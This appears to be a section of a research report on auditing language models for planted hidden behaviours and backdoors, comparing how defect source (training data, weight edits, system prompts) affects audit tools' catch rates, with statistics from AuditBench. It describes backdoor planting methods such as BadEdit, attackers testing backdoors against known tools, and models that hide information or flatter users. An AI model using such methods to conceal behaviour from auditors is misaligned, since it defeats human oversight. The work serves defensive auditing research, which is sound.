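Intent also matters for the response. A company that discovers sabotage has to ask who had access and what else they changed, even if it repairs the model the same way it would after an accident. The attacker may also have tested the backdoor against known tools, which could make it harder to find. But planted triggers tend to work more reliably than accidental shortcuts, as in TrojAI's traffic-sign round, and this can make them easier to find.

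### Which grouping predicts success?

For someone testing audit tools, the most important of these criteria is whether a grouping predicts which tools will work. One way to measure this is to ask how much of the variation in a tool's results lies between groups:

share explained = Σ w_g (p_g − p)² / (p(1 − p))

Here p is the overall catch rate, p_g is the catch rate in group g and w_g is the share of models in that group. For tool A, the group catch rates differ from the overall rate by 0.4, −0.4 and 0. The numerator is about 0.107 and the denominator is 0.25, so source explains 43 percent of the variation for tool A, compared with none for tool B.

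This measure favours groupings with many categories. If a tester sorted 60 models at random, three groups would explain about 3 percent of the variation on average, and 14 groups would explain about 22 percent. Anyone comparing a grouping by three sources with a grouping by 14 behaviours has to correct for this, or test each grouping's predictions on new models.

AuditBench provides a partial test, because all its hidden behaviours entered through training data. In 60 of 64 audits using plain chat, the agent identified the model that withholds information from people who might harm animals. It identified the model that agrees with users' mistakes in 17 of 64. Across both sets of audits, the type of behaviour explains 47 percent of the variation in success, and source explains none because it was the same in every audit.

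The numbers look more precise than they are. Treated as independent, the 64 audits would give intervals of 85 to 98 percent and 17 to 38 percent. But for each behaviour, they cover only four models, with 16 audits of each. If repeated audits of a model tend to agree, the effective sample size is roughly

64 / (1 + 15r)

where r is the correlation between audits of the same model. With r = 0.5, the 64 audits are worth about eight independent ones. If every audit of a model gave the same result, they would be worth four, and a score of one out of four has an interval of 5 to 70 percent. Szablewski and colleagues attach a similar warning to their own Wilson intervals, which ignore the dependence between verdicts that share evidence.

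The best tool also varies by behaviour, as AuditBench's results with the automated auditor Petri showed, so a tester can't rank behaviours simply from easy to hard. An auditor with enough resources should probably run audits both with and without Petri, although the gain depends on how often the two kinds of audit miss the same models.

How the researchers trained the behaviour into the model matters a lot for some tools and little for others. Among models with supervised training against confession, plain chat succeeded in 40.2 percent of audits of document models and about 34 percent of audits of transcript models. Its overall rate of 35.5 percent implies an average of about 34 percent for the two groups with KTO. Scaffolded text completion did more than twice as well on document models as on transcript models.

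Results also depend on what the tester can access. Szablewski and colleagues ran activation oracles on their Italian-food models with and without the original model for comparison. The results differed greatly between training methods when the original model was available, but were roughly the same when it wasn't. A tester who had tried only one set-up would have reached the wrong conclusion about whether the training method matters in the other.

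Source could still explain much of the variation between classes, however much variation there is within one. AuditBench can't test this.

### Planting the same behaviour through every source

In most of the evidence so far, defects with different sources also behave differently. The 2020 experiments compared a background shortcut, wrong labels, reset layers and unfamiliar pictures, which differ in nearly every way. If a heat map reveals the background shortcut but misses the reset layers, the reason could be the difference in source, or that a background occupies part of the picture.

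To separate the two, a tester would have to plant the same behaviour through each source and run the same tools on all the models. If the behaviour were a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions, the tester would fine-tune a model on examples of it for the data version, edit the parameters directly for the weight version, and put an instruction in an unmodified model's system prompt for the input version. The system prompt places the cause in what the model receives, although it is not a mismatch with training in the sense of the 2020 scheme.

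Direct editing is practical for at least some behaviours. Reese and colleagues note that it usually needs orders of magnitude fewer examples than fine-tuning. One method, BadEdit, often makes a backdoor work nearly every time while hardly affecting ordinary performance. Other methods can tie a backdoor to a concept instead of a fixed phrase, as the submarine habit would require. A diffuse habit such as flattery might be harder to edit in.

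The versions would have to match in how strongly the behaviour appears and how rarely it appears in unrelated answers. Each source needs its own controls without the defect, such as a model trained on the same prompts with normal answers for training data, a model with a harmless edit for weights, and a model with an innocuous system prompt for deployment inputs. The auditors should have the same budget and should not know which version they have.

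Testing two or more behaviours could show whether a tool's catch rate depends on the behaviour or the source. If the tool caught 80 percent of cases of one behaviour and 20 percent of another, whatever the source, source would be a poor basis for testing it. If, for both behaviours, it caught 80 percent of the versions that came from training data, 50 percent of those from weights and 20 percent of those from deployment inputs, source would be a good basis. Source is more likely to matter for some behaviours and not others, in which case the tester would have to report each combination of behaviour and source separately.

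The design would settle some results in advance. A tool that only compares weights can't find a behaviour that comes from a system prompt, because the weights are unchanged, and a search of the training data can't find a direct edit to the weights. The results are an open question for tools that could in principle detect all three versions, such as chat with an investigator agent or an activation reader.

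The experiment would need about 42 independent models per source to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 70 and 40 percent. Running more audits on the same few models would not be a substitute.

A brief search found no study that crosses all three sources in this way. The closest is Szablewski and colleagues' comparison of seven training methods. They also made six models that showed the same behaviours only because of an instruction in the prompt, so the study covers deployment inputs, but it doesn't include direct edits to the weights.

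Even this partial comparison was hard to balance. In five of the six prompted models, the behaviour's frequency was within 2.8 percentage points of that in the corresponding trained model. In the sixth, the behaviour appeared in 62.5 percent of relevant answers, compared with 77.5 percent for the trained model. The prompted models also showed the behaviour in 1.5 to 12.5 percent of unrelated answers, compared with at most 1.0 percent for the trained models in the main results. The researchers therefore left the prompted models out of their main comparison and tested them only with activation oracles.

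Their results also show how much a tool's settings can matter. They applied the logit lens to the difference between each submarine model and its original, and added up the probability it gave to relevant words. At the last layer, the total was 69 percent for a model trained on transcripts alone and 3 percent for the one from the rerun preference stage. One layer earlier, the order was reversed, with 0.3 percent for the transcript model and 1.2 percent for the other. A tester running a crossed experiment would have to fix such settings in advance, since the choice of layer could change which source looks easier to audit.

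*BackdoorLLM* (2024) covers more routes of entry, with backdoors planted through training data, weights, hidden states and written reasoning. It analyses defences only against the data-poisoning attacks, because few public defences existed for the others, so it doesn't compare tools across routes.
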